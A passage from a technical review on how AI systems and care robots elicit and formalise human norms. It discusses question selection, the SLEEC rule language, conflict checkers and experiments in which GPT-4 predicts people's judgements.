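This design would need changes to work for norms. If the user says that interrupting a visit is worse than interrupting a nap, that ranks the two but does not establish whether either is acceptable. The formula also adds up the features, so each one always counts in the same direction. It therefore cannot represent reasons that reverse with the circumstances, as Dancy describes, unless someone lists the relevant combination as a separate feature.

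Later systems extend the calculation to freely worded questions. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that estimates the gain of such questions from a sample of hypotheses, because the exact gain can't be computed in practice. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* trains language models to imitate how a Bayesian program asks questions. The skill did not carry over to types of puzzle left out of training.

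### When the true rule is not on the list

Suppose the user's actual standard is rule C plus a ban on speaking while she prays. All four candidates allow the robot to speak then, so the expected gain from asking about prayer is zero, and a system that chooses questions by expected gain will never ask about it. It asks about naps and television, gets answers that fit rule C, and raises that rule's probability from 25 to 75 per cent, even after allowing for errors. The robot will then interrupt her prayers, and the calculation gives no sign of the problem.

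It would not help either if she volunteered the information. Under each of the four rules, there is the same one-in-ten chance that she would say, by mistake, that the robot must wait while she prays. Hearing this answer therefore leaves the rules' probabilities unchanged, and the program in effect treats her most important answer as an error.

Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the assumed model reproduces the truth. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) points out that the usual calculation averages over possible true values of the unknown, and that with a wrong model no true value exists. According to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), the damage is worse than in ordinary statistics because the experimenter also uses the faulty model to choose which data to collect. An experimenter who is sure that a relationship is a straight line may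 measure only at its two ends and so miss a bend in the middle.

One remedy is to use some questions to test whether the list is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for experiments that would expose a faulty model. In an interview, that means occasionally asking about a situation on which all the candidates agree, and adding a new candidate if the answer contradicts them. Open-ended questions serve a similar purpose. Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version of OPEN could look for new features when its uncertainty rises, but this would not have helped in the example of the user's prayers, where the uncertainty fell.

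### Answers that would reverse a judgement

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues trained a model to ask about facts that would change the verdict on everyday conduct. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but not if that person is a toddler, so a good question is whom the coffee is for. The time of the offer matters much less.

The question model learns by trial and reward. It proposes a question, and a second model makes up two answers, one that strengthens the usual judgement and one that weakens it. Another program merges each answer with the original situation. Delphi, an earlier model that judges short descriptions of conduct, then gives each version probabilities of being bad, acceptable or good. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how much they differ.

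Suppose Delphi rates coffee for a colleague 5 per cent bad, 15 per cent acceptable and 80 per cent good, and coffee for a toddler 90, 8 and 2 per cent (these figures are invented). The divergence between the two sets of ratings is 0.68 bits out of a possible 1. If asking about the time of day only moves the ratings from 5, 15 and 80 per cent to 10, 20 and 70, the divergence is about 0.01, so that question scores close to zero.

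A judgement can reverse more than once. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, winning a game seems good until the player admits to stealing and lying, then seems wrong until he explains that it was a board game called "Lie, Cheat and Steal". Questions in their data that had both a strengthening and a weakening answer most often began with "why". When they paid people to write questions for training, they discouraged yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" about the coffee.

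For the robot, this method would favour asking who is on the phone over asking which phone she is using. But the reward doesn't account for how likely each answer is, so a question can score highly because of something that almost never happens. The reward also depends on models to generate the imagined answers and to judge them. If neither model's output reflects that prayer matters to this user, a question about prayer earns no reward, much as it had no expected gain when prayer was missing from the list.

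### What misunderstandings reveal

Human interviewers often find a good follow-up question by noticing that they are confused. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, simulated 34 interviews in which one analyst questioned people with ideas for new software. One customer wanted an app that showed how long the next bus would take and where it was. The analyst could not see why anyone who knew the waiting time would need the position. The customer explained that if the bus was stuck in traffic, he would go to another street and take something else. He had not thought to mention this, though it was the purpose of the app.

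Another customer mentioned fines for sorting rubbish wrongly, which the analyst had never heard of. In the customer's town, the bins stand inside apartment blocks and the authorities fine the residents. In both conversations, the customer had left out something he took for granted, and the analyst's confusion showed where the gap was.

Ferrari and colleagues collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. By their count, clearing up the ambiguity brought out unspoken knowledge or a need neither side had thought of in 91 per cent of cases in interviews with computer scientists and 96 per cent in interviews with experts in other fields. The researchers rated their own interviews, however, and present the figures as part of a "vision paper", not as a test of its ideas. The figures also cover only the ambiguities the analyst noticed.

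An interviewer who misreads an answer without noticing learns nothing from it. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement could change. The analyst assumed she meant its speed and moved on. The customer meant its direction, but this became clear only because she later happened to describe sequences of movements to one side and the other.

Language models may be especially prone to this mistake, because they can produce a plausible reading of almost any remark. If the user says she needs "a bit of quiet after lunch", the model can easily write down "nap" and move on. It could instead list several readings, such as a nap, a prayer or low spirits, and ask her which is right whenever the robot would act differently under each. It can also rephrase her answer so that she can object. The analyst caught several misreadings by rephrasing what customers had told him.

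### What documents add

Sometimes the person does not know the answer. A mechanical engineer told Ferrari's analyst that a new regulation made him ask every seller of a component for an offer. The analyst doubted that this was possible, and the engineer turned out not to know what the regulation required, so somebody had to look it up.

Systems usually consult documents through retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages, searches for those closest in meaning to the current topic, and gives them to the language model along with the interview so far. For the robot, the documents could include the care plan, the home's policy on mealtimes, past complaints and the manager's decisions on them, and the log of when carers served each meal.

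*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation can work out what matters in a workplace before it evaluates an AI system there. Language models can go through policies and logs, pull out constraints and unusual cases, and propose topics for discussion. People still have to explain the incentives, time pressure and informal workarounds in conversation. In an invented example, a railway company wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs. Recruiters are allowed to override the ranking, but in practice they have begun to trust whoever comes top, which an interviewer would be unlikely to learn from the procurement documents.

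A mismatch between policy and practice is a good reason to ask a question. Suppose the care plan sets lunch at noon, but the log shows that carers usually bring it at twenty past. When asked about the delay, a carer explains that the user prays at noon. This rule was missing from the list of four, and the log helped reveal it because it recorded what people did, regardless of what anyone thought might matter. If the carer had instead explained that the kitchen was short of staff, the delay would not be a norm.

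Documents can also distort the answers. If the system shows the user the policy before asking for her view, the policy may act as an anchor and pull her judgement towards it. Holmes and colleagues raise a similar worry about their railway, where a chatbot's summary of an applicant may influence how recruiters see the application itself. It is safer to ask first, record the answer, then show the document and ask again. If she changes her mind, the system can ask whether the document reminded her of something or merely sounded official. Holmes and colleagues also warn that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

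Some tools turn a document directly into logic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. The customer uploads a document, and the tool extracts formal rules and variables for the customer to review. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a study of financial AI agents that uses the underlying method, a language model translates the document and stores each rule in both a formal language and plain words. A care home's policy might produce one variable for whether the user is on the phone, another for how many minutes late lunch is, and a rule that links them.

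Such a policy has the same blind spot as the list of four rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the tool may find the claim valid. AWS has since added test questions generated automatically from the same document. These can reveal errors in the translation but are unlikely to reveal omissions in the document.

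Logic works best when the facts are clear. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) used a language model only to extract facts from a question, for instance about airline baggage, and left the reasoning to a solver. In most of their comparisons, this worked better than giving the model the policy as text, and it used about a tenth of the tokens, the units of text a model processes. A model can extract the weight of a suitcase from a question, but if the rules don't define when a user is "occupied", the model has to judge that itself while extracting the facts, before the solver starts.

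### Drafting and replaying

Once the system has answers and documents, it can draft a rule such as "When lunch is ready, tell the user within ten minutes, unless she is on the phone, with a visitor, napping or praying; in that case, tell her when she has finished." It then applies the draft to cases the user has already judged and lists those where the result differs from her judgment.

Suppose the draft agrees with her on 18 of 20 cases. In one of the other two, she slept until three and missed the meal she takes her tablets with. The obvious repair is to let the robot wait no more than 45 minutes. A second replay shows that this fixes the nap, but the robot now breaks into an hour-long visit from her sister, a case the draft had got right. The limit should therefore apply only to naps:

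Remind(t) ↔ LunchReady(t) ∧ [ ¬Occupied(t) ∨ ( Napping(t) ∧ Waited(t) ≥ 45 ) ]

The remaining case is the phone call in which her daughter asks about lunch. No wording of the rule will fix this case for a robot that cannot follow a phone call, so the user has to choose which mistake she would rather accept.

*SCOPE* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into programs, automates this kind of repair. It gives a language model the cases that the current program gets wrong, along with similar cases that it gets right, and tells the model not to change the correct results. The model should prefer a small change if only a few cases fail, but if many do, the structure of the policy may be at fault. In 2026, Amazon's tool gained a similar function that revises a policy until it passes the customer's own tests.

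The person correcting the draft also has to understand what it allows, which is difficult once it is in formal code. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain such code fluently but imprecisely. Their tool first computes exactly which requests a policy permits, then has a language model simplify the description, and discards any simplification that differs too much from the computed result. In a user study, this raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39 to 93 per cent. The policies in the study set permissions for cloud computing, where a reviewer can know in advance what should be allowed. The robot's user could read an accurate summary of the draft rule and still not see what is wrong with the rule until a particular lunchtime comes up.

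Because its author wrote the repairs to fit the replayed cases, the final draft still needs a test on held-out ones.

### Rules from repeated corrections

Programmers who work with AI agents draft rules this way every day. Many keep a rule file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of every session. In spec-driven development, a team writes down what it wants before an agent produces any code. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, propose that the rule file also hold the team's standing norms, which otherwise exist only in the heads of senior engineers.

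They illustrate this with an invented team whose agent keeps writing code that catches every kind of error and only logs it, although the team's convention is to translate each error into a specific type. After a senior engineer makes the same correction three times, the team turns it into a general clause, reviews it as it would any code change, and adds it to the file. An automatic check displays the clause whenever new code breaks it. Díaz and colleagues add that the agent could draft the clause itself when it detects that a human keeps changing its work in the same way, and the team would only have to approve it.

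This kind of elicitation takes very little effort by the formula that Li and colleagues proposed, since the engineer was going to correct the code anyway. It also relies on what she does at work rather than what she predicts she would do. But it finds only the norms that the agent breaks while somebody is watching, and in a care home each of those violations harms someone. Díaz and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with made-up examples and no measurements.

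*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a loop in which a reviewer's comment becomes a rule only if it points to a general class of mistake. Each rule records the comment that prompted it, its scope and its rationale, so a team can later judge whether the reason still holds. *TellOnce* (2026) extracts conditions and exceptions from a correction as well, and compares the result with the existing rules before adding it. If the meaning or scope of a correction is unclear, the system does not activate a rule.

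Rule files need this upkeep because they tend to grow. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites research that found bloated files and contradictory instructions. It also describes mixed evidence on whether such rules improve an agent's work. The files researchers have examined mostly contain build commands, coding conventions and summaries of a program's structure, with few rules about security or safety.

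Repeated corrections also leave open how general the rule should be. Three corrections to the payments code could reflect a rule for payments, a rule for the whole program, or one engineer's taste. An agent that drafts the clause has to pick one, and a busy team may approve whatever it picks. The agent would learn more by showing the team code that the payments rule allows but the program-wide rule forbids, and asking whether anyone would reject it.

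## Case studies of specialists writing rules for care robots and health systems

Builders of care robots and health software have often asked specialists such as ethicists, lawyers and doctors for norms, instead of interviewing the people who will live with the machine. Their case studies describe turning a principle such as autonomy into a rule that a program can check.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

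With GenEth, an early program, ethicists only judged cases and the software wrote the rules. Anderson and Anderson (2014) give each possible action a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of his lane on an empty road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting his autonomy, while leaving him alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, which is 2 points better on lane-keeping and 2 points worse on autonomy, so the program records the case as (2, −2). In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist prefers leaving him alone, which scores the same on lane-keeping and 2 points better on autonomy, so the case is (0, 2).

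GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum score for each duty until the principle no longer accepts any case with the two actions swapped. If this also shuts out a correct verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to let it back in. From the two driving cases it learns to prefer action a to action b if

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

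where Δlane is a's score for staying in lane minus b's, and Δautonomy is the same difference for autonomy. The case of the object satisfies the part in brackets, and the case of the drifting driver satisfies Δlane ≥ 1. With the actions swapped, the cases become (0, −2) and (−2, 2), and neither satisfies the principle.

GenEth can also reveal distinctions that the ethicists have not stated. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the cases differ in a way nobody has recorded. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists must then name another feature or use a finer scale. For the mealtime robot, such a feature might be whether the caller is asking about lunch.

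A principle can fit every case it was learned from and still contradict itself on a new one. GenEth's principle, learned from six driving cases, has five clauses. One ranks an action higher if it keeps the car in its lane better, and another ranks an action higher if it better prevents imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child. Taking control from him would keep the car in its lane but hit the child, so the lane clause ranks taking control higher and the harm clause ranks leaving him alone higher. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine it, but that depends on someone thinking of those cases.

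Five ethicists each answered 28 questions in a test of GenEth, on topics that included medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. Sixty per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, so the figure partly measures whether other ethicists share the original verdicts. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

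A later version guided a robot continuously. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it compared actions on features such as honouring commitments, minimising harm and respecting autonomy, and could justify choosing one action over another by showing how the two compared on these features.

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. But ethicists can agree on matters they have no right to decide. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* objects that when an organisation picks a few people to choose a robot's norms, the robot may impose on others what those few people think is good for them. This objection is strong for norms about a user's own meals and medication but weaker for norms that protect visitors or staff, because the liberal principle behind it leaves people free only as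 long as they do not harm others.

### From a principle to something the robot can detect

Researchers at the Universities of York and Toronto have involved a wider range of people and had them write the rules directly. They call the norms SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu and colleagues set out a five-stage process in which the team lists what the robot can sense and do, elicits the rules, checks them for faults, builds them into the robot, and verifies that the design obeys them.

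The list of abilities comes first because a robot's abilities affect which norms apply, and some norms require further abilities. A camera that recognises residents raises questions of privacy. Under the duty of care, a robot that can tell when someone is unwell also needs a way to get help. For the mealtime robot, potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define two tasks: assisting in cooking a simple pasta dish, and calling for support after a fall or in a fire.

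Each entry on the list is either an event or a measure. An event happens at a particular moment. For example, a timer issues the event MealTime, and the event InformUser makes the robot speak. A measure, such as userOccupied, is a reading the robot can take whenever it needs one.

Stakeholders then choose an observable proxy for each principle. For autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent, which the robot reads as the measure humanAssents. Next, the team asks what each of the robot's abilities is for and how the proxy should limit it. Calling for support after a fall protects the user, so it becomes the base rule, and her refusal becomes a defeater.

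Much of the norm can be lost at this step. A user who says "no, no, I'm fine" from the floor may mean it, or she may be embarrassed or concussed. The measure humanAssents is false in all three cases, so no rule can treat them differently, as a good carer would, until somebody adds another measure.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same process and calls its exceptions "hedge clauses". Experts and stakeholders review the base rules for further concerns, add clauses or new rules, and repeat this until they have addressed every concern they identified and removed every conflict. They may therefore stop simply because nobody can think of another concern. Calinescu and colleagues themselves list the lack of a formal stopping criterion as an open problem.

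### The rule language

The stakeholders write their rules in a small formal language that resembles English. The mealtime rule is

when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

Five words do most of the work.

| Word | What it introduces | At mealtime |
|---|---|---|
| when | The event that triggers the rule, with any condition on it | Lunchtime arrives |
| then | The response that the rule requires or forbids | Tell the user |
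| within | The deadline for a response, or the length of a ban | Ten minutes |
| unless | A defeater, which may have a response of its own | If she is occupied, remind her later |
| otherwise | A fallback if the response misses its deadline | Alert a carer within five minutes (an invented addition) |

An "unless" clause, or defeater, changes what the robot has to do, whereas an "otherwise" clause, or fallback, applies when the robot fails to do something it had to do.

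Before checking a set of rules, the method of Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, removes the defeaters and expresses them as conditions. The mealtime rule becomes

when MealTime and not userOccupied then InformUser within 10 minutes

when MealTime and userOccupied then RemindLater

This version shows that the robot checks whether the user is occupied only at the moment lunchtime arrives. If she is free at noon and her phone rings at 12:03, before the robot has spoken, the rule still requires it to speak by 12:10, even if she is still on the call. A carer who had agreed to "not when she's occupied" would be surprised that the rule requires this.

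### Faults that a program can find

People with different jobs and priorities write incompatible rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five well-formedness issues, which are faults that a program can find in a set of rules on any subject.

| Issue | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a clash with other rules | "Speak within 10 minutes of lunch" and "Say nothing for 15 minutes after lunch is ready" |
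| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a clash in some circumstances | A rule about falls blocks a call that a rule about fires requires |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply the rule | "Speak within 20 minutes" beside "Speak within 10 minutes" |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something stakeholders want to prevent | It postpones lunch until evening |
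| Over-restrictiveness | The robot cannot do something it is for without breaking a rule | It may not call for help for an unconscious person |

The York group's checker compares rules two at a time, while the Toronto group's considers the whole set. Suppose a robot must approach the user within five minutes of lunch being ready, must speak within five minutes of approaching her, and must not speak in the first ten minutes after lunch is ready. It could obey any two of these rules but not all three, because together they require it to speak by minute 10 and forbid it to speak until minute 10 has passed.

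Toronto's checker turns each issue into a question about whether any possible history of events satisfies a set of statements. If R is the set of rules, a rule r is redundant when no history satisfies the other rules and breaks r:

(R without r) together with "not r" is unsatisfiable.

To test whether the rules R are insufficient, stakeholders describe a harm c, and the program looks for a history that satisfies both R and c. If it finds one, the rules permit the harm. To test whether the rules are over-restrictive, stakeholders describe a purpose p that the robot must be able to achieve. If no history satisfies both R and p, the rules block that purpose.

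The mealtime rule fails the insufficiency test once somebody writes down the concern that the robot might not tell the user it is lunchtime until two hours have passed. The program then produces a history in which the user was occupied at noon, the robot issued RemindLater, and nothing more happened. If nobody writes the concern down, the rule passes. The tests can therefore find harms that stakeholders can name but have failed to prevent, but not norms that never came up.

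Feng and colleagues had eight technical and non-technical stakeholders write 233 rules for nine case studies, from care robots to drones that look for tree disease. Although these specialists had thought carefully about each rule, Feng and colleagues found 62 issues in the rules. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 issues for 233 rules, without explaining the difference.

### A fall and a fire

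The mealtime robot's other two rules show how such a fault arises. With shortened event names, they are

when SmokeAlarm then CallSupport within 2 minutes

when HumanOnFloor then CallSupport within 4 minutes unless not humanAssents then not CallSupport within 4 minutes

Both seem reasonable. Suppose the user falls, tells the robot not to call anyone, and a minute later the smoke alarm sounds.

| Minutes after the fall | Fire rule | Fall rule with a four-minute ban | Fall rule with a one-minute ban |
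|---|---|---|---|
| 0: she falls and refuses help | Does not apply yet | Forbids a call | Forbids a call |
| 1: the alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Forbids a call | Forbids a call |
| 2 | Still requires a call | Forbids a call | Allows a call |
| 3: the deadline for the call | Last chance to obey | Forbids a call | Allows a call |
| 4 | Already broken if the robot has waited | Forbids a call | Allows a call |

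Under the four-minute ban, the robot has to break one of the rules. More generally, if the alarm sounds s minutes after the fall, the robot must call between minutes s and s + 2. A ban of b minutes covers that whole period when

s + 2 ≤ b, or s ≤ b − 2.

With a four-minute ban (b = 4), the rules clash if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes when they discuss the conflict, but as four in their table of rules. They also say the rules clash if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, but neither ban length produces that result.

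They fix this by shortening the ban to one minute. With b = 1, a clash would require s ≤ −1. If the alarm follows the fall, that is impossible, and the robot always has at least a minute in which it may call. A negative s means that the alarm came first. Suppose the alarm sounds at noon and the robot has not yet called at 12:01, when the user falls and refuses help. The ban then lasts until 12:02, which is also the deadline for the call. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this clash.

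The repair makes the rules compatible by changing what they protect. The user's refusal used to block the robot's call for four minutes and now blocks it for one, after which no rule prevents the call. A robot may also still wait a minute before reporting a fire because its user had declined help with a fall. She probably meant that she could get up by herself, and had no view about fires. A defeater could lift the ban whenever the smoke alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues describe such a priority when they explain how the robot would apply its rules, but their revised fall rule does not contain it.

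The fall rule has another fault, which a different check reveals. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot may not call for help when she needs it most. The revised rule therefore applies the ban only if the user refuses and is also responsive:

when HumanOnFloor then CallSupport within 4 minutes unless (not humanAssents and userResponsive) then not CallSupport within 1 minute

The new measure requires the robot to have a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a reply. The check recovered something close to a tacit norm, since any carer would call an ambulance if a resident did not answer and would think this too obvious to mention. But the check worked only because someone had stated that the robot's purpose included such calls.

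A robot can also break a sound rule because of how its engineers designed it. In another example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot is designed to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. A verification program simulates a fall while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get assent and call, so it misses the four-minute deadline and the engineers have to change the design.

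### Relations that nobody wrote down

A program that checks rules for conflicts treats the names in them only as labels. Suppose one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees at once that a muted robot cannot warn anybody, but the program reports no conflict because it has no information connecting the two events. Stakeholders leave such connections unsaid because everyone they work with already knows them, which makes the connections relational knowledge in Collins's sense.

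*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to supply the missing connections. Its method, RAINCOAT, prompts the model to identify how two events, or two measures, are related. For example, two events might be impossible at the same time, or one might always come before the other. The model must justify each answer before giving it. In early trials it produced too many relations and gave them arbitrary confidence scores, so the researchers dropped the scores and added examples to the prompts. A program removes answers that contradict each other, and stakeholders then accept or reject the rest.

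They tried this on nine existing sets of rules. The model proposed 103 relations, and a majority of the stakeholders accepted 53, of which 27 were pairs of events that cannot happen together. With the accepted relations added, the checker found six new vacuous conflicts and seven new redundancies, and the stakeholders considered all 13 relevant.

Nine of the 13 issues concerned DAISY, a system that guides patients through assessment in an emergency department, and the other four concerned a forest drone and a health monitor. The mealtime robot's rules gained five relations and no new issues. For a system that warns self-driving cars about emergency vehicles, the stakeholders rejected 19 of 25 proposals. Reviewing a case took them between 4 and 30 minutes, which seems like little time to spend to find five rules in DAISY that could never take effect without a clash.

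These results show that a model can supply some of what people leave unsaid if people check its proposals, but they don't show how much the model missed. For a dressing robot with 96 events and measures, the method produced no relations, and the researchers had no independent list of true relations to compare this with. The relations also concern facts, such as whether a door can be both open and locked, so they don't establish which of two mutually exclusive responses the robot should choose.

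### Unguided, guided and checked

The RAINCOAT study also compared ways of eliciting rules. Two pairs of stakeholders, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor, wrote rules for Tabiat, a phone app and sensors that track the symptoms of chronic lung disease, and for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia at home. Without guidance, stakeholders applied the SLEEC principles to whichever of the systems' abilities they chose. The guided approach had them work through the abilities systematically, and the full method added automatic checks and repairs.

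| Method | Product | Authors of the rules | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Tabiat | Philosopher and psychologist | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided | Casper | Lawyer and doctor | 57 | 24 | 12 |
| Guided and checked | Tabiat | Lawyer and doctor | 28 | 0 after repairs | 0 after repairs |
| Guided and checked | Casper | Philosopher and psychologist | 26 | 0 after repairs | 0 after repairs |

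Feng and colleagues report 34 issues in the guided set, but its 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies add up to 36. Their results table also gives 36, with 22 vacuous conflicts, 2 situational conflicts and 12 redundancies.

The unguided rules had no faults because they were few and each dealt with something separate, but they covered fewer of the product's abilities. Guidance led people to consider abilities they would otherwise have skipped, though it left them with 57 rules, too many to compare by hand. Adding the checks at least doubled the working time. The stakeholders needed about three rounds of repairs on average. The tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness made them more confident that they had written enough rules, and those who had earlier worked without these tests regretted it.

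The cause of the differences is harder to identify. Casper had 57 rules without checking and 26 with it, but different people wrote the two sets. The philosopher and the psychologist may simply have written fewer rules than the lawyer and the doctor would have. Some of the missing rules may have been duplicates, and others may have expressed norms only one pair thought of. With one pair and one product in each condition, the study cannot separate these explanations.

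The stakeholders were also co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues separated the people who developed the method from those who evaluated it, which reduces the risk that people were judging their own method. Still, co-authors are not typical users, and they have more reason than most people to keep using a formal language through several rounds of repairs.

The comparison measures only how many rules there are, how much they cover and whether they fit together. No person with dementia, relative or carer judged whether Casper's 26 rules would make the robot behave acceptably. Rules that don't conflict could still allow it to correct a confused man in front of his grandchildren. GenEth's small test came closer to measuring acceptability because it compared a principle's outputs with people's judgments, but those people were ethicists and many of the questions were not new.

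### Making the faults easier to repair

A checker is useful only if the people who wrote the rules can understand its results. Kolyakov and colleagues watched eight specialists, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, use the first version of Toronto's tool. Users had to guess why it rejected a rule, and the cause could be a typing error. Each conflict report also listed the value of every measure at every moment, and the case studies averaged 25 measures. The new version, LEGOS-SLEEC, catches typing errors as users write and lists only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules.

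Four people then tried both versions, each on different cases. All four worked faster with the new one, and their average time fell by about two fifths for situational conflicts and by about half for insufficiency. Times also differed widely between people. On the conflict in the mealtime robot's rules, the doctor needed less time with the old version than the philosopher or the software engineer did with the new one. For insufficiency, LEGOS-SLEEC also points out existing rules that involve the same events. This helped when it listed three rules, but a list of nine was no more useful than reading the whole set.

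Kleijwegt and colleagues tested York's tool, SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain conflicts and suggest two repairs for each, with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of four faulty rules with the model's help, then another 25 minutes to repair a different set without it. With the model, one group repaired all four rules in 12 and a half minutes and the other took the full 25. Without it, each group repaired only two rules in the time allowed. Participants said they felt more confident with the model, though some of its suggestions contained syntax errors.

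The researchers report that the model cut both the time and the number of attempts per repaired error by 63 per cent. Since the groups always used the model first, practice should have helped them when they later worked without it, but tiredness may have had the opposite effect. Two groups are too few to tell which effect was larger.

The test counted a repair as successful if it removed the conflict, and the model can propose deleting a rule as a repair. Deleting the fall rule would end its conflict with the fire rule, but it would also remove the user's right to refuse help. A group short of time has good reason to accept such a suggestion. To check whether a repair preserves the norm, someone would have to describe a fall followed by a fire to residents and carers who have not seen the rules, ask what the robot should do, and compare their answers with what the repaired rules require.

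## Experiments in which people answer the questions

Li and colleagues compared people's judgements with a model's predictions on a larger scale than any of the care-robot studies. Their 388 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and, for one topic, from computer science courses at American universities. Each participant spent up to five minutes explaining their views and then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the explanation and tried to predict each judgement.

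### Five minutes with GPT-4

Each participant dealt with one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a paragraph describing their views. Others responded to invented cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions from GPT-4. For the articles topic, two further groups labelled real news stories, which a program picked either at random or to cover a wide range of subjects.

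| | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wrote a paragraph | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| People who answered GPT-4's questions | 92 | 91 | 58 |
| People who labelled news stories | 61 | – | – |
| New cases each person judged | 16 | 28 | 54 |
| Significant advantage for questioning | Yes | None shown | Yes |

Of the three topics Li and colleagues studied, stealing bread is the closest to a norm. Taste in articles is a preference, and email addresses have a published technical standard, although the researchers asked participants only for their intuitions. One participant said that it is not acceptable for someone who can afford bread to steal it just because the shop is closed, since breaking in would damage the shop. A good follow-up question would be whether an unlocked door makes a difference.

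For each new case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes. Its score was the probability it assigned to the participant's answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. Li and colleagues then subtracted from this the score GPT-4 achieved with no information about the participant.

They also repeated the forecasts for each minute of the interview and took the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for methods that learn quickly. If one method gains 0.10 in the first minute and nothing more, while another gains 0.02 a minute for five minutes, both end with a gain of 0.10, but their areas are 0.45 and 0.25.

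A weakness of this score is that it rewards confidence as well as knowledge. If a participant has a 70 per cent chance of saying yes, an honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, whereas a forecast of 1 scores 0.7. An interview could therefore raise the score just by making GPT-4 more confident. Li and colleagues also measured how well the forecasts ranked the cases a participant accepted above those she rejected, which does not depend on confidence in this way. The general pattern held, but the gains were smaller and varied more, so significant differences were harder to show.

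### What the questions added

GPT-4 predicted people better after questioning them than before on all three topics. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Li and colleagues conclude that questioning significantly outperformed the other methods for articles and email addresses. They found no significant advantage of questioning over a written paragraph for the topic of stealing bread.

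In an earlier version, released in 2023, Li and colleagues reported that questioning beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. That tally included differences too small to be significant, and the published version omits it. The total of 10 is also hard to reconstruct, since three kinds of question on three topics make only nine comparisons.

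For email addresses, the advantage of questioning is measured against a weak baseline, because participants' paragraphs on that topic made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information did. Only the invented cases improved significantly on GPT-4's unaided guesses.

The experiment found no significant difference for stealing bread, but with about 30 people for each format, it could have missed a modest advantage for answering questions over writing. People may also find this topic easier to write about because they have heard such cases discussed before. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well their paragraphs covered their views, before and after seeing the new cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles but only from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread, which fits that explanation.

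Questioning also took no more mental effort than writing, and participants generally found invented cases and yes-or-no questions less demanding. Its main benefit may have been speed. Fewer differences between the methods were significant on the final score than on the time-weighted one, and Li and colleagues infer that questioning yields information quickly and then levels off. People writing rules for a care home have more than five minutes, so speed matters less to them than what each method would still miss after an hour.

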